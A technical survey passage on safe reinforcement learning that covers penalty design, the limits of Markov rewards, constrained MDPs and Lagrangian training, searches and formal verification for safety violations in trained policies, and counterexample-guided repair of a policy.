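Suppose a slip ended the run in the two-route example. The rewards for single steps range from −1 to 9, the longer route takes 8 steps, and the routes differ by 0.01 in their probability of a safe ending. The formula then gives a penalty of 10 × 8 / 0.01 = 8,000, although about 390 would be enough. A penalty of 1,000 makes the longer route optimal, which contradicts the claim by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that any penalty weaker than the formula's leaves the optimal policy unsafe.

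*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim. According to its theorem, if a safe way to reach the goal exists, any penalty below the task reward makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. But the proof treats the task reward as a single constant and applies the penalty to violating runs from their first step. Neither assumption holds for the two routes. Suppose the robot loses 2 points at every step after a slip, for the rest of an endless run, with $\gamma = 0.99$. That penalty is below every task reward, but it adds up to at most 200 points, so the short route still beats the long one by about 2 points on average.

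### Large penalties in training

Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones made training take longer. They tested penalties from 0 to 5 on a small grid with a lava cell, where random actions replaced a quarter of the robot's choices. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step.

One reason is that a larger penalty makes returns noisier. With a slip probability of 0.01, the average return over 100 runs of the short route has a standard error of about 5 points when the penalty is 500 and about 80 points when it is 8,000. Saving one step is worth 1 point, so that improvement is hard to detect while the policy keeps slipping. A policy that explores at random near a hazard may also learn to avoid the whole area, including the goal, before it finds a safe way through.

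A larger penalty doesn't always slow training, though. In a first-person shooter game, Omi and colleagues found that raising the penalty greatly reduced violations during training, and the final policies earned the same expected reward.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues compute the penalty instead of choosing it by hand. Their program tracks the highest and lowest returns it has predicted for any state so far and uses the gap between them. This estimate assumes that $C$ is 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it when the environment is random.

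Miller and colleagues used their formula to train rules for switching between two controllers of simulated vehicles and aircraft, with the maximum run length in place of $n$. For runs of 400 steps and $\gamma = 0.995$, this gives a penalty of about 1,500 times the largest reward. Training still didn't always produce a safe policy. They checked the network after each round and kept the best safe version. In one scenario, no version was safe until they doubled the width of the network.

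### Rules about history

A penalty for entering a state cannot enforce a rule that depends on what happened earlier. Omi and colleagues use a grid based on the game Minecraft, in which lava is forbidden until the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, for instance to build a bridge. The same move onto a lava cell can therefore be a violation in one run and allowed in another. If the state records only the agent's position, any reward based on the state and action will be the same for both moves.

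The remedy is an automaton like the one for the valve rule. For the lava rule, it needs four modes: no wood yet, wood collected, workbench visited, and rule broken. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use such an automaton in training. At each step, a labelling function identifies which relevant facts hold in the new state, such as "at the workbench", and the program updates the mode and gives a reward based on it.

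This doesn't require the transition probabilities, because the program can update the mode during the run. For the lava rule, the automaton multiplies the number of states by up to four. The policy also needs the automaton after training, because its choice of action depends on the mode.

A correct automaton can still be hard to learn from. When Omi and colleagues trained agents with only the final, most complicated rule, the agents didn't explore the most rewarding parts of the grid. Agents that started with simple rules, such as "never touch lava", and moved on to more permissive ones earned more reward and broke the rules less often.

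### What rewards cannot express

Some tasks have no suitable reward without added memory. Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and either opens or closes a valve in each. Opening both valves overloads the system and closing both shuts it down, so a policy is acceptable only if it opens exactly one. The state records which room the robot is in, but not the position of the other valve.

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the total discounted reward for always opening the valve in rooms 1 and 2, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the totals for always closing it. The two acceptable policies earn $a_1+b_2$ and $b_1+a_2$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $a_1+a_2$ and $b_1+b_2$. Both pairs have the same sum:

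$$(a_1+b_2)+(b_1+a_2) = (a_1+a_2)+(b_1+b_2)$$

No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. If the state also included the other valve's position, a simple penalty would be enough.

This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They prove that no Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state, can express certain tasks. This is true whether tasks are defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

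Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it needs a complete model of a finite environment. They show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both. An engineer who is unsure how the environment behaves may therefore have no reward that works in every case. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) address similar limits for tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens.

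Alur and colleagues consider the task of maximising the probability that a run stays safe forever when the transition probabilities are unknown. They prove that no single discounted reward is right for all possible transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

Suppose one action causes a violation immediately with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to permanent safety. Another leads to a state with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at every step, which makes a violation certain in the long run. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted penalty is about 1% of the full penalty for the first action and about 0.01% for the second, so the second action has the lower expected penalty however large the full penalty is. A discount factor much closer to 1 would correct the choice, but for any fixed factor below 1, a small enough chance of violation per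 step causes the same problem.

Miller and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this result. The theorem guarantees a safe policy only where a completely safe one exists, and its penalty for random transitions depends on how small the transition probabilities can be.

Replacing the discounted sum with a long-run average solves the problem in principle. Alur and colleagues use a two-mode automaton that gives a reward of 1 per step until a violation and 0 per step afterwards. The long-run average is 1 for a run that stays safe forever and 0 for any other, so its expected value equals the probability of staying safe. However, no automaton of this kind works in every environment for the specification "this event happens infinitely often".

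Safety specifications are also hard to learn. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a bound, known in advance, on how many times they will output a policy that is far from optimal. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a bound for safety specifications over unlimited time. They add that Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, obtained the same result for every temporal-logic formula whose truth isn't settled within a fixed number of steps. After a million safe steps, for example, the data cannot rule out a one in 100 million chance of failure per step, which would make a violation certain over an endless run.

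These impossibility results don't apply to specifications with a deadline, such as "no violation within 400 steps", because 400 steps are enough to tell whether a run satisfies the specification. Most simulated control tasks have such a limit.

### A cap on expected cost

A penalty also cannot set a limit between never violating the specification and violating it whenever that earns more reward. In the two-route example, the optimal policy switches completely from one route to the other at the break-even penalty of 400. At exactly 400, every mixture of the two routes earns the same, so the reward does not favour any of them.

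A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward as it is and adds a separate cost. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define the problem with a cost function $C$ and a threshold $d$:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \le d$$

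The cost is 1 for a step that violates the safety requirement and 0 for every other step, and the run ends at the first violation. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation, except that discounting makes late violations count for less.

If the cap on violations in the two-route example rises from 0.001 to 0.005, the best permitted policy takes the short route half the time and earns 4 before penalties. A policy that always takes the same route must take the long one, and earns 2.

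An average limit of this kind is weaker than "never", even when the cap is small:

- It averages over starting conditions. If one start in 1,000 always leads to a violation and all the others are safe, the expected cost is 0.001, which is well within a cap of 0.005.
- It usually discounts. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to violate the specification at step 530 has an expected cost of about 0.0049, which also meets the cap.
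- If runs continue after a violation, costs add up. One run with 50 violations then costs as much as 50 runs with one violation each, so the average doesn't show how many runs failed.

Setting the cap to zero removes most of this gap. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have zero probability. The cap still doesn't cover starting conditions that have zero weight in the average.

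### Lagrangian training

The most common way to train under a cap is to turn it into a penalty whose size changes during training. For the two routes, with $x$ again the probability of taking the short one, the combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

$$L(x,\lambda) = 2 + 4x - \lambda\,(0.01x - 0.005)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current penalty. Training alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase $L$. The other raises $\lambda$ if violations exceed the cap and lowers it, though never below zero, if they are under the cap.

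If $\lambda$ starts at zero, the policy moves to the short route, which violates the specification twice as often as the cap allows, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 400, the long route becomes better and the policy switches to it. Violations stop, $\lambda$ falls below 400, and the policy switches back. At $\lambda = 400$ the objective equals 4, the return of the best permitted policy, for every $x$, so maximising it does not keep $x$ at one half. Real training swings between the routes more gradually, but an engineer who stops at the wrong moment still gets a policy that violates the cap, or one that has a return of 2 when 4 was possible.

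Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, criticise this family of methods for being numerically unstable and not guaranteeing safety during training. Some alternatives, such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO), enforce the cap at every update, but Wagener and colleagues note that these methods need more computation and can also be unstable.

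With a cap of zero, $\lambda$ can only rise, because the measured cost never falls below the cap, so the method behaves like an ever-growing penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested CPO and a Lagrangian method with this cap on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, with ten training runs per method. Under both methods, the robot earned high returns but kept colliding with hazards at a fairly high rate, much as it did under unconstrained training. With the learned penalty, it collided far less often and earned lower returns.

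That comparison covers one difficult task and algorithms from 2017 and 2019, so it is weak evidence about newer algorithms. Its result contrasts with the excess caution that Fan and colleagues reported in 2026, but the two are compatible, because they consider limits above zero, and a method that adjusts its penalty by trial and error can end up above or below the limit.

Wagener and colleagues propose a method that keeps training itself safer. A backup policy takes over whenever the action that the new policy proposes is too much riskier than the backup's own choice. The learning algorithm treats the takeover as the end of the run, with a reward of −1. After training, the new policy runs without the backup. Its discounted probability of a violation exceeds the backup's by at most $\varepsilon$, the amount by which training fell short of the optimum. Compared with any other policy, it loses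 at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

in return, where $P$ is the probability that the other policy would trigger a takeover. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $P$ is 200. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 100, and the bound carries information only when $P$ is below one half. In simulated robotics tasks, the method had only a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard constrained methods had.

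### Choosing between retraining and repair

Neither retraining nor repair can achieve more reward than the best safe policy. The choice between them depends on how much of the existing policy is worth keeping and how much effort it takes to train and test a new one.

Retraining makes sense when nobody has tested or deployed the policy yet, or when the safe behaviour differs from the current behaviour in most runs. A robot that always takes the short route has never practised the long one, so a repair would have to teach it most of the task again. Retraining also suits failures caused by missing training conditions, such as the cart-pole failures in Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's paper. If the policy will continue to learn after deployment, the engineer needs to correct the reward even after repairing the policy, because further training on the old reward could undo the repair.

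Repair has the advantage over retraining when the policy has already passed extensive tests. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, so 3,000 clean runs are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A retrained policy starts with no such evidence. If a repair changes the policy's actions in only a few states, earlier test runs that never reached those states remain valid, because the repaired policy would have acted the same way in them. A repair that updates a whole neural network by gradient steps loses this benefit unless the engineer checks that actions in other states haven't changed.

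Training can also take a long time. Miller and colleagues used 4 million simulated steps for each network, not including the search for good training settings. A fast simulator can run that many steps quickly, but a physical robot taking ten steps a second would need more than four and a half days of continuous operation, starting with a policy that acts almost at random. Retraining may be impossible if the original reward or training data is no longer available, whereas some repair methods work without the data.

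A requirement may arrive after training, for example when a regulator adds a rule or a customer moves the robot to a building with a new restricted area. Berducci and Grosu mention that a realistic autonomous-driving application has more than 200 requirements to consider. If a single reward combines them all, adding a term changes the balance among the others, and retraining may alter behaviour that nobody wanted to change. A repair can treat the new requirement as a separate condition and leave the original reward alone, provided some policy can satisfy both the old and new requirements.

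## Stating the specification and searching for violations

Before engineers can repair a policy, they have to find the runs in which it violates the specification. A program can search for these runs if it can check each run's record for violations. The search is faster if the program can also compute how close each run came to a violation.

A rule in ordinary words is too vague to check for violations. "The lander must not tilt near the ground" leaves open what height counts as near, how much tilt is too much, and whether a brief tilt matters. Language-model agents usually receive their rules in ordinary words too, such as "do not edit the test files". That instruction is not a formal specification until someone defines which operations count as an edit. Without a definition, two people can read the same log and disagree about whether the agent broke the rule.

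### From a sentence to a number

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta make the lander's rule precise by requiring the angle $\alpha$ to be at least −0.5 whenever the height $h$ is below 5. In their example, $h$ lies between 0 and 10 and $\alpha$ between −1 and 0.

A robustness value turns such a rule into a number that is negative when a run breaks the rule and rises as the run moves further from breaking it. Single comparisons are easy to convert. "The angle is at least −0.5" becomes $\alpha + 0.5$, and "the height is at least 5" becomes $h - 5$. Four operations then build up longer rules, with $\rho$ for the robustness value:

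$$\rho(\text{not } A) = -\rho(A)$$

$$\rho(A \text{ and } B) = \min\{\rho(A),\, \rho(B)\}$$

$$\rho(A \text{ or } B) = \max\{\rho(A),\, \rho(B)\}$$

$$\rho(\text{always } A) = \min_t\, \rho(A \text{ at step } t)$$

"And" takes the smaller of its parts' values because one broken part breaks the whole rule, while "or" takes the larger because one satisfied part is enough. "Always" is an "and" over all the steps of a run, so it takes the smallest value over those steps. Boetius and Leue use this minimum to define the safety value of a starting state, which is negative exactly when that state is a counterexample.

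"If A, then B" means "not A, or B". The lander's rule therefore says that the height is at least 5 or the angle is at least −0.5, and its value in a single state is

$$\max\{h - 5,\; \alpha + 0.5\}$$

Here is a landing in three steps:

| Height | Angle | $h-5$ | $\alpha+0.5$ | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.7 | 3 | −0.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −3.7 |

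The lander tilts a lot at height 8, where the rule allows it, and straightens up as it descends. The lowest maximum is 0.1, so the run obeys the rule, and its margin is smallest at height 4.

The last column shows the result of adding the two terms instead. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta start from the violation, "height below 5 and angle below −0.5". Both terms are negative in a violation, but the paper minimises their sum and treats any negative sum as a violation. At height 1 and angle −0.2, the sum is −3.7, which signals a violation although the lander is well within the angle limit. The maximum is 0.3, which correctly indicates no violation.

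The sum never misses a real violation, because two negative numbers always have a negative sum, but it does raise false alarms. With angles between −1 and 0, it is negative at every height below 4.5, so it flags every landing. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta normalise the variables before combining them, which reduces the error without removing it. Dividing each term by the width of its variable's range gives the state at height 1 and angle −0.2 a score of −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, which is still a false alarm. An engineer who repaired the policy on such runs would be changing correct behaviour.

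Small errors in a rule can also make the search unreliable. As printed, the tilt rule in the paper's lander experiment requires an angle above −1 or below 1 near the ground. Every angle satisfies that, so no search could find a violation. The cart-pole rule requires a pole angle greater than 0.2, so a balanced pole would count as a failure. The intended wording was presumably "and" in the lander rule and "less than" in the cart-pole rule. Testing a specification on a few runs that are obviously safe or unsafe would catch such mistakes before the search begins.

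The sign of the maximum doesn't depend on the units, but its size does, and the size guides the search. At height 8, the value is 3 whether the angle is −0.2 or −0.7, so until the lander is low, the value doesn't guide the search towards starts that make it tilt. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta avoid this by modelling each term separately, and cite earlier work in which separate models uncovered more counterexamples than a single one. A program can still use the maximum to decide which runs are violations.

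Rules about the order of events need minimums and maximums over stretches of time. For the valve that must stay open for three seconds after opening, the value at each step depends on the next three seconds. If the record shows only "open" or "closed", the value jumps between two numbers, so there is no slope to guide the search. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta require a smooth, continuous function of the run, and say their method can't handle temporal specifications.

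A robustness value describes one run, so to check a limit on the probability of violation, an engineer has to estimate the share of runs from each start that have a negative value.

### Random testing and Bayesian optimisation

Random testing draws a starting state from the permitted set, runs the policy, computes the robustness value and repeats. It needs only a simulator and a distribution of starting states. As with the 3,000 clean runs earlier, if $N$ independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate under that distribution is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. The method is therefore slow when failures are rare.

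Bayesian optimisation needs fewer runs because it uses the results so far to choose the next run. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use it to search for the parameters $p$ with the lowest $f(p)$, the robustness value of the resulting run. For cart-pole, $p$ consists of seven numbers: the four parts of the starting state, the mass, the length of the pole and the strength of the push.

After each run, the program fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean and a variance for every untried $p$. The model assumes that nearby parameters give similar values, with correlation

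$$\kappa(p, p') = e^{-|p-p'|^2}$$

Let $K$ be the matrix of correlations between the settings tried so far, $k$ the vector of their correlations with a new setting, and $f$ the vector of observed values. If the model starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, its predictions for the new setting are

$$m = k^{\top} K^{-1} f \qquad\qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - k^{\top} K^{-1} k$$

Suppose the program has made one run, which gave a value of 0.5. For a setting at distance 0.5 from that run's setting, the correlation is 0.78, so the model predicts a value of 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.63. At distance 2, the correlation is 0.02, so the model predicts about 0.01 with a standard deviation of almost 1.

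The program then picks the setting with the largest expected improvement,

$$EI(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; f_{\text{best}} - f(p))\right]$$

where $f_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest value so far. This is 0.31 for the nearer setting and 0.69 for the more distant one, so the program tries the distant one next. As results accumulate, the variances shrink and the predicted means matter more. The search gradually moves from exploring the space to closing in on settings that probably fail.

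Ordinary Bayesian optimisation searches for a single minimum, so it may return one counterexample or several nearly identical ones. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use an extension that removes the failure area around an explored run from the search space, so later runs fall outside it. They allow 200 runs per search.

The method relies on the robustness value changing smoothly. A tiny change in the starting state can make a robot pass an obstacle on the other side, and the value may then jump. The search can also miss a narrow failure region between the tested settings. Finding no violations in 200 runs is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof. It also doesn't give a failure rate, because the program didn't choose its runs at random.

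### Searching where the data is thin

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine a formal check with a search of situations that the available data hardly covers. Their method has five steps:

1. Group similar states from recorded runs into the nodes of a graph, and estimate the probability of moving from one node to another.
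2. Train a risk critic, a network that predicts the future safety cost of an action. Label a node unsafe if its predicted risk exceeds a threshold.
3. Use Storm, a program for checking probabilistic systems, to compute whether the graph reaches the goal without entering an unsafe node with at least the required probability.
4. If Storm finds no violation, run the policy from the recorded states with the highest predicted risk. At each step, five separately trained networks represent the current state and action. Strong disagreement between them suggests that the data hardly covers this situation. If they agree, alter the state in the direction that increases the error in the policy's value estimate, up to a set number of times.
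5. Record a violation if the risk critic's prediction exceeds a threshold.

Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks and a simulated insulin-dosing task, with a budget of 100 runs. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. They still ran the search, which found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in the other navigation task, more than either of two competing search methods. In the insulin task, the competing method DRLFuzz found the most violations, 100, but they were much closer to the existing data. DRLFuzz was also the fastest method and found more varied violations in both navigation tasks.

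These counts are predictions rather than confirmed failures. The published algorithm records a violation when the risk critic's output is high, sometimes for an altered state that no run has reached. Le and colleagues treat a large distance from the data as a sign of novelty, but the state could also be physically impossible. The critic is also least reliable far from its training data. The search would therefore be a falsifier only if it confirmed each case by running the policy from a permitted start.

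The formal check has a similar weakness, because the graph it relies on can misrepresent the policy. The action shown in the graph matched the policy's own action in over 83% of nodes in one navigation task, but in only 51% of nodes in the maze task and 37% in the insulin task. With a graph this inaccurate, a violating path that Storm finds may not correspond to any real run, although Le and colleagues conclude that any such violation means the policy is certainly unsafe.

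They also prove that the probability of missing a violation is at most a chosen $\delta$. The proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a node already marked as high-risk, which is much of what the search is meant to establish. The bound doesn't depend on how many runs the search makes.

A policy that passes a check on an approximate model needs a second test. Storm found no violations by the shielded policy in the approximate model of either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the other task.

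### Model checking and reachability analysis

A verifier has to cover every permitted starting state, so it works from a description of the policy and the system instead of sample runs. Model checking explores the possible sequences of states, and can cover all of them if there are few states and the transitions are known. A neural network with continuous inputs has infinitely many possible states, so *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) uses bounded model checking, which covers all runs up to a chosen length $k$.

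The user supplies three conditions: $I(x)$ for permitted starts, $T(x, x')$ for possible steps from one state to the next, and $B(x)$ for bad states. A solver then looks for states $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ that satisfy

$$I(x_1) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i)$$

The formula is true when the sequence starts in a permitted state, every step is possible, and at least one state is bad. If no such sequence exists, no run of length $k$ violates the rule.

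The network is part of $T$, because the next state depends on the policy's action. Most networks that solvers can handle use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the solver fixes which of these two cases applies to each unit, the network is linear and the problem reduces to linear inequalities. A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations of cases, although solvers can usually rule out many of them together. For runs of length $k$, the program contains $k$ copies of the network, which raises the worst case to $2^{kn}$. Eliyahu and colleagues checked one rule on a network of only 48 neurons. The checks took seconds up to $k = 3$ and hours at $k = 7$ and 8, and timed out after 24 hours at $k = 9$.

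If the environment is too complicated to describe exactly, the engineer can define $T$ to include every possible step and some impossible ones. A proof is still valid because it covers every possible run. A counterexample might contain an impossible step, so the engineer has to replay it to check whether it can actually occur.

Showing that no violation occurs within $k$ steps does not rule out violations in longer runs. Ruling them out for runs of any length requires an invariant, a condition that every permitted starting state satisfies, every possible step preserves, and no bad state satisfies. Eliyahu and colleagues leave the search for invariants to future work.

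Reachability analysis instead computes a region that contains every state the system could be in after each step. If none of these regions touches the unsafe set, the policy is safe for the period covered. Suppose a state $x$ starts between 0 and 1, the policy chooses the action $a = -x/2$, and the next state is $x + a$. The next state is really $x/2$, which lies between 0 and 0.5. A simple calculation of bounds treats $x$ and $a$ as independent and gives

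$$[0, 1] + [-0.5, 0] = [-0.5, 1]$$

If states below −0.3 are unsafe, this region includes some of them, even though no run reaches them. Splitting the starting states at 0.5 gives two smaller regions, $[-0.25, 0.5]$ and $[0, 0.75]$. Neither reaches −0.3, so the policy is safe for this step. Splitting takes a lot of computation when the state has many dimensions. Some methods also use these regions to guide the repair.

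The methods differ in what they need and in what their results mean:

| Method | What it needs | A reported failure | An empty result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A simulator and a distribution of starts | Real in the simulator | Failure rate probably below $3/N$ under that distribution |
| Bayesian optimisation | A simulator, parameter ranges and a fairly smooth robustness value | Real in the simulator, if the robustness value is correct | This search found nothing within its budget |
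| Le and colleagues' method | Recorded runs, a simulator and a learned risk critic | A prediction that needs replaying | Neither the approximate graph nor the critic indicated a failure |
| Bounded model checking | The network and a description of every possible step | Real if the description is exact, otherwise needs replaying | No violation within $k$ steps, if the description includes every real step |
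| Reachability analysis | The network and bounds on how the system moves | A possible violation that needs a finer calculation or a replay | No violation over the period covered, if the bounds are valid |

A verifier that runs out of time has not produced an empty result. The question remains open.

### Audits of trained policies

Eliyahu and colleagues checked three published controllers: Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet; Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality of streamed video; and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster. They wrote ten requirements that a sensible controller should meet and found violations of six. For most of the others, they found no violation but checked only runs up to a limited length.

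Aurora broke two of its four requirements. It could keep lowering its sending rate to the minimum and stay there, even with close to the minimum delay and no lost packets. It could also hold its rate steady under heavy packet loss, when it should have slowed down. Pensieve could stream a whole short video at the lowest quality even though every part had downloaded quickly. This happened at every video length tested, from 12 to 36 seconds. It met the opposite requirement, not to keep choosing higher quality on a very slow connection. DeepRM broke three of its four requirements, including both rules against starting a job when the processors and memory are fully in use.

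Four of the six violations, one by Aurora and three by DeepRM, were safety failures, meaning they broke rules about what must never happen. Of the other two, Aurora's broke the rule that it should eventually speed up, which requires something good to happen, and Pensieve's only gave viewers a poor picture. All four safety failures appeared within a single decision, so they didn't depend on a long chain of events.

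The reward probably contributes to the violations. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve avoids high quality because its reward heavily penalises pauses in playback. They also checked Aurora at several points during training. The two requirements that the final network met already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the other two never held.

Eliyahu and colleagues warn against using these results to judge the original systems. They replaced Aurora's activation functions with ReLUs and retrained it, and they made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic. Some of the original systems also have manual rules that override bad decisions, so a deployed system might avoid failures that the audit showed could occur in the modified networks.

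Five years later, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, checked Pensieve again, along with other network controllers. Earlier audits of such controllers mostly tested behaviour around inputs that a person had picked. Zangooei and colleagues instead let the solver choose any input $x$ within a range, together with a small change $s$, and compared the policy's two actions:

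$$f(\pi(x),\, \pi(x+s)) \le d \quad \text{for all permitted } x \text{ and } s$$

Here $f$ measures the change in action and $d$ is the largest change allowed. One rule for Pensieve was that a faster connection should not sharply lower picture quality. Another was that small measurement errors should not cause large changes in action. The paper calls this second kind of rule robustness, which is unrelated to the robustness value of a run.

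For each pair of actions that would break a rule, the program uses a solver to check whether any permitted inputs produce that pair. Pensieve has six quality levels, and the test counted a drop of three or more levels as a violation, which gives six pairs to check for the connection-speed rule. If a check did not finish within ten minutes, its result was recorded as "unknown".

Zangooei and colleagues trained two sizes of Pensieve network, one with about 103,000 parameters and one with about 27,000. Their rewards during training were almost identical, but their verification results differed substantially, and the smaller network had about 45% fewer unknown results. In the larger network, violations of the connection-speed rule became less common during training, but a few remained at the end. Some checks that had passed failed after more training. An engineer choosing between the networks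 on reward alone would have missed these differences and changes.

The unknown results became more common as the solvers covered more of the input space. Most checks succeeded when each input was limited to the middle 60% of its range, but with 19 or more varying inputs, these middle ranges together make up less than 0.01% of the space. They may contain most of the inputs that occur in practice, but a proof for that region doesn't cover inputs outside it.

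The most striking failure came from CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity between groups of users on a mobile network. All its inputs lie between 0 and 1. When the network was almost idle, changing them by no more than 0.001 made the controller allocate 29 units of capacity instead of 3. This version of CMARS was one of the two that obeyed the rules best overall, so a controller with few violations could still have severe ones. Adding a layer to another version increased its violations, so larger neural networks were not reliably safer.

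These checks cover one decision at a time and allow any combination of inputs within the ranges. Some combinations may never occur, and a sudden change in allocation may do little harm if the controller corrects it at the next step. An engineer would have to simulate the failing cases to find out.

Verification can also help choose between policies. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) applies it to robots that must reach a target in an unknown area without a map. Given a pool of trained policies, the method rules out those that may collide with something or go round in circles. The paper reports that this worked better than gradient attacks, which look for failures by changing the inputs in the direction that most affects the network's output. If several policies earn similar rewards and one passes, selecting it avoids a repair.

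### What "often" can mean

In these audits, "often" refers to the number of trained policies with at least one violation, not the number of their runs that fail. One real counterexample is enough to show that a policy violates a "never" specification. The failure rate across runs matters when a specification limits the probability of violation, and when deciding how urgent a repair is.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's search found an average of about 174 failures on cart-pole, with a budget of 200 runs. This 87% is the failure rate under a directed search, not an estimate of how often the policy fails in ordinary runs. Suppose a policy fails only when three parameters all lie in the top tenth of their ranges. Uniform random testing would hit this region about once in 1,000 runs, while a directed search could find a failure on almost every run after locating it. The count also depends on the budget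 and on how much space the search removes after each failure. In a continuous space, any failure region that isn't just isolated points contains infinitely many failing starts, so the number found doesn't measure the region's size.

Ranges that are too wide can produce irrelevant failures. An engineer might let the cart's mass vary by half in either direction to be thorough, although the real cart's mass hardly changes. Failures at the extremes then occur in the simulator but don't matter for that cart unless someone puts a load on it.

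A result such as six violations out of ten requirements depends on which requirements the researchers chose. Researchers who want to demonstrate a new checking tool have good reason to pick rules that a policy might break, and a different list could give a very different proportion. The audits also cover only policies that someone chose to examine and whose networks are small enough for the solvers. These policies aren't a random sample, so the audits can't establish what share of all trained policies would fail.

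To estimate how often a policy fails in use, an engineer needs runs drawn from the conditions of use, for example with starting states taken from operating logs. If failures are too rare for this, the engineer can sample the dangerous region more heavily and weight each run by its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. The sum of the failing runs' weights, divided by the total number of runs, then estimates the failure rate. This works only if the test could have drawn every failing condition that occurs in use and its sampling probabilities are known. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation doesn't provide these probabilities, because it picks each setting by maximising a formula instead of drawing it at random.

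## Refining a policy on its own failures

A search for violations produces a set of failing runs. An engineer can add these to the training conditions and train a new policy from scratch, but Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use them to correct the existing policy. They train a temporary second policy on the failing runs, then shift the original policy towards the second policy's actions in the states where the original went wrong. They report that this removed the failures on small simulated control tasks with much less training than starting again.

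### The correction loop

One round of the method has four steps:

1. Search for failures with Bayesian optimisation, using 200 test runs, and keep every run that violates the specification.
2. In each failing run, find the first state that breaks the specification and go back to a state before it.
3. Train a sub-policy from those earlier states, using the task reward plus a weighted term for violations.
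4. Update the original policy so that it becomes more likely to choose the sub-policy's actions.

The engineer can then search the updated policy for new failures and repeat the round.

The paper calls the first violating state the saddle point, a term unrelated to saddle points in calculus. In the grid example, the run from the lower start breaks the rule on its second square, so it is enough to go back one step and have the agent move up instead of left on the first square. A car going too fast to stop needs a correction many steps earlier, and the paper gives no rule for how far back to go.

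The sub-policy's training return for a run is

$$R' = R + \beta\,\varphi$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\varphi$ is the run's score against the specification, which is negative for a violation. The weight $\beta$ is 10 in the settings that Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, list for all their tasks. How much this deters violations depends on the units. If a lander exceeds its tilt limit by 0.1, it loses 1 point, while a successful landing earns more than 200. A sub-policy could therefore maximise $R'$ and still violate the specification. As printed, the formula also gives safe runs a bonus for a large margin, which can make the sub-policy more cautious than the specification requires.

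The sub-policy can't replace the original, because it trains only on failing runs and doesn't learn the rest of the task. On a simulated two-legged walker, the search found about 41 failures in the original policy and 145 in the sub-policy.

### The modified PPO ratio

In ordinary PPO, the probability ratio compares the new policy with its predecessor. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta replace it with

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_c(a \mid s)}$$

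where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy under correction, whose parameters the update changes, and $\pi_c$ is the sub-policy. The program samples actions from the sub-policy and keeps only those that lead to a run without violations. Since the original policy should copy all of these actions, the advantage is 1 for each of them. With the clipping limit at 0.2, the objective for one action is then $\min(r,\, 1.2)$.

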